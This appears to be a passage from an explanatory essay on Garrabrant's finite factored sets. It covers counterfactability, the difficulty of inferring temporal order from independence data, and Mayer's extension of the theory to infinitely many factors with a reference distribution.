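This puts the lesson of the cholesterol example in terms of histories. Total cholesterol has what Spirtes and Scheines called a determinate effect on heart disease whenever the total is counterfactable relative to the disease. It can also have one when two routes happen to carry the same risk, which a definition based on structure alone doesn't cover.

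Garrabrant's forum post "Counterfactability" (2022) applies the idea to single events, calling an event counterfactable if it screens off everything upstream of it. He uses this to define evidential counterfactuals, which treat the event as something learned, and causal counterfactuals, which treat it as something brought about. He says he is not advocating these definitions, only showing that his framework can express them.

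None of this reproduces the ordinary intervention on the sensor. An experimenter who forces the display to read "light" changes neither the lamp nor whether the sensor has misread it. In the factored space, Y always equals X xor Z, so changing Y requires changing X or Z. To represent the forced display, the modeller must add a factor for the experimenter's action, as with the tarpaulin on the lawn.

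### Getting from data to a factored space

The proofs of order in these examples were done by hand. A general method would take any database of independences and dependences and compute which orders follow from it. In 2021, Garrabrant did not know whether this problem is decidable, meaning whether an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer in finite time.

One approach is to search through factored spaces of increasing size. If the search finds a model that fits the data and violates a proposed order, the order doesn't follow from the data. But not finding one proves nothing without a bound on how large the models need to be, which nobody had. Hidden factors can make a model much bigger than the set of observed outcomes. To show that an order does follow, a program could search for proofs like the one for the two bits. Garrabrant thought this might at least produce good examples,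 but it was unclear whether the search could be efficient.

The database is another obstacle, because the number of derived variables grows very quickly. Three bits have eight outcomes, which we can group in 4,140 ways, and four bits have sixteen, which we can group in about 10 billion ways. A conditional independence involves three of these variables, so even for three bits there are about 70 billion ordered triples. Testing them all would be slow, and chance would produce many false results, any one of which might make the database inconsistent.

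The data also have to come from many repetitions. When Filan asked how someone could find the factored set behind their own life, which they can't repeat many times, Garrabrant said that causal graphs have the same difficulty. His method makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat many times. He added that he planned to use factored sets mainly for reasoning about agents, without probabilities.

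Selection complicates the inference further. If the clerk logs only some of the sensor's reports, the data cover only part of the factored space, and this selection can make independent variables dependent in the log. To allow for this, Garrabrant suggests letting some outcomes of the model correspond to no observation. More models then fit the data, so we can infer less about temporal order.

Kehrenberg (2022) noted in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* that there was little secondary literature on the formalism. His examples are standard cases from work on causal graphs. He already knew their structure, so he could write down the factored sets directly without solving the inference problem.

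### Infinitely many outcomes

Garrabrant's theorems cover only finite sets, but he wants to extend them because structural time might suit continuous time better than causal graphs do. A causal graph divides a process into steps, with arrows from parents to children, while structural time has no parents, only earlier and later. The slides use Conway's Game of Life as an example, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. The factors are the cells of the starting grid, and the history of a cell after t steps is the square of starting cells within distance t of it. One cell is strictly before another exactly when it is earlier and close enough to influence it, much like events in relativity.

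With infinitely many factors, a smallest set that fixes a variable may not exist. For example, the factors could be an infinite sequence of coin flips, and the variable could be whether only finitely many land heads. Dropping finitely many flips never changes the answer, so any set that contains all the flips after some point fixes the variable. No flip belongs to all of these sets, so a smallest set would have to be empty, but the empty set doesn't fix the variable.

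The link between histories and probabilities also fails. The questions "are all the flips heads?" and "are all the flips tails?" seem to share all their factors, because neither can be answered without every flip. Yet if the flips are independent, at least one of the events "all heads" and "all tails" has probability zero. An event of probability zero is independent of everything, so the two questions are independent under every allowed distribution.

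Mayer extends the theory to any number of factors, with any range of values, by fixing a reference distribution in which the factors are independent. He considers only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to it, which means they give probability zero to every event that has probability zero in the reference. Statements about histories need only hold with probability one.

This resolves both coin problems. If "all heads" has probability zero in the reference distribution, the answer to that question is "no" with probability one, so the question counts as constant and has an empty history. The same is true of the question about finitely many heads, because when the flips are independent, Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that one of its answers has probability one. Garrabrant had noticed in the interview that taking the overlap of all sufficient sets gave the right result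 here, but he was unsure whether this was a coincidence, and he didn't like the definition.

Conditioning also has to change, because if Z varies continuously, each of its values has probability zero, and we can't work out a history separately for each value as in the finite theory. Mayer instead defines the history as a random set of factors, which can differ from one outcome to another, and chooses it for all the values of Z at once. His main theorem is that, as in the finite theory, X and Y are independent given Z under all the distributions considered that make the factors independent if and only if their histories given Z are disjoint with probability one. The extended theory can therefore include the velocities of gas molecules as continuous variables, where the finite theory had to treat them as a finite list of values.

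With finitely many outcomes, we can find a history by checking whether an event is a product. Mayer gives a counterexample showing that the corresponding test doesn't always work with infinitely many outcomes.

The reference distribution also limits what the theorem covers. In the finite case it makes no difference, because we can choose one that gives every outcome a positive probability. For infinitely many coin flips, no choice is equally neutral. If the reference distribution uses fair coins, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one, whereas with coins that land heads 60% of the time it approaches 0.6. Each of these limits has probability zero under the other distribution, so a theorem that uses fair coins as its reference doesn't apply to the biased ones. A modeller can change the bias of finitely many coins, but can't change the bias of all of them by the same amount.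 Mayer suggests removing the reference distribution in future work.
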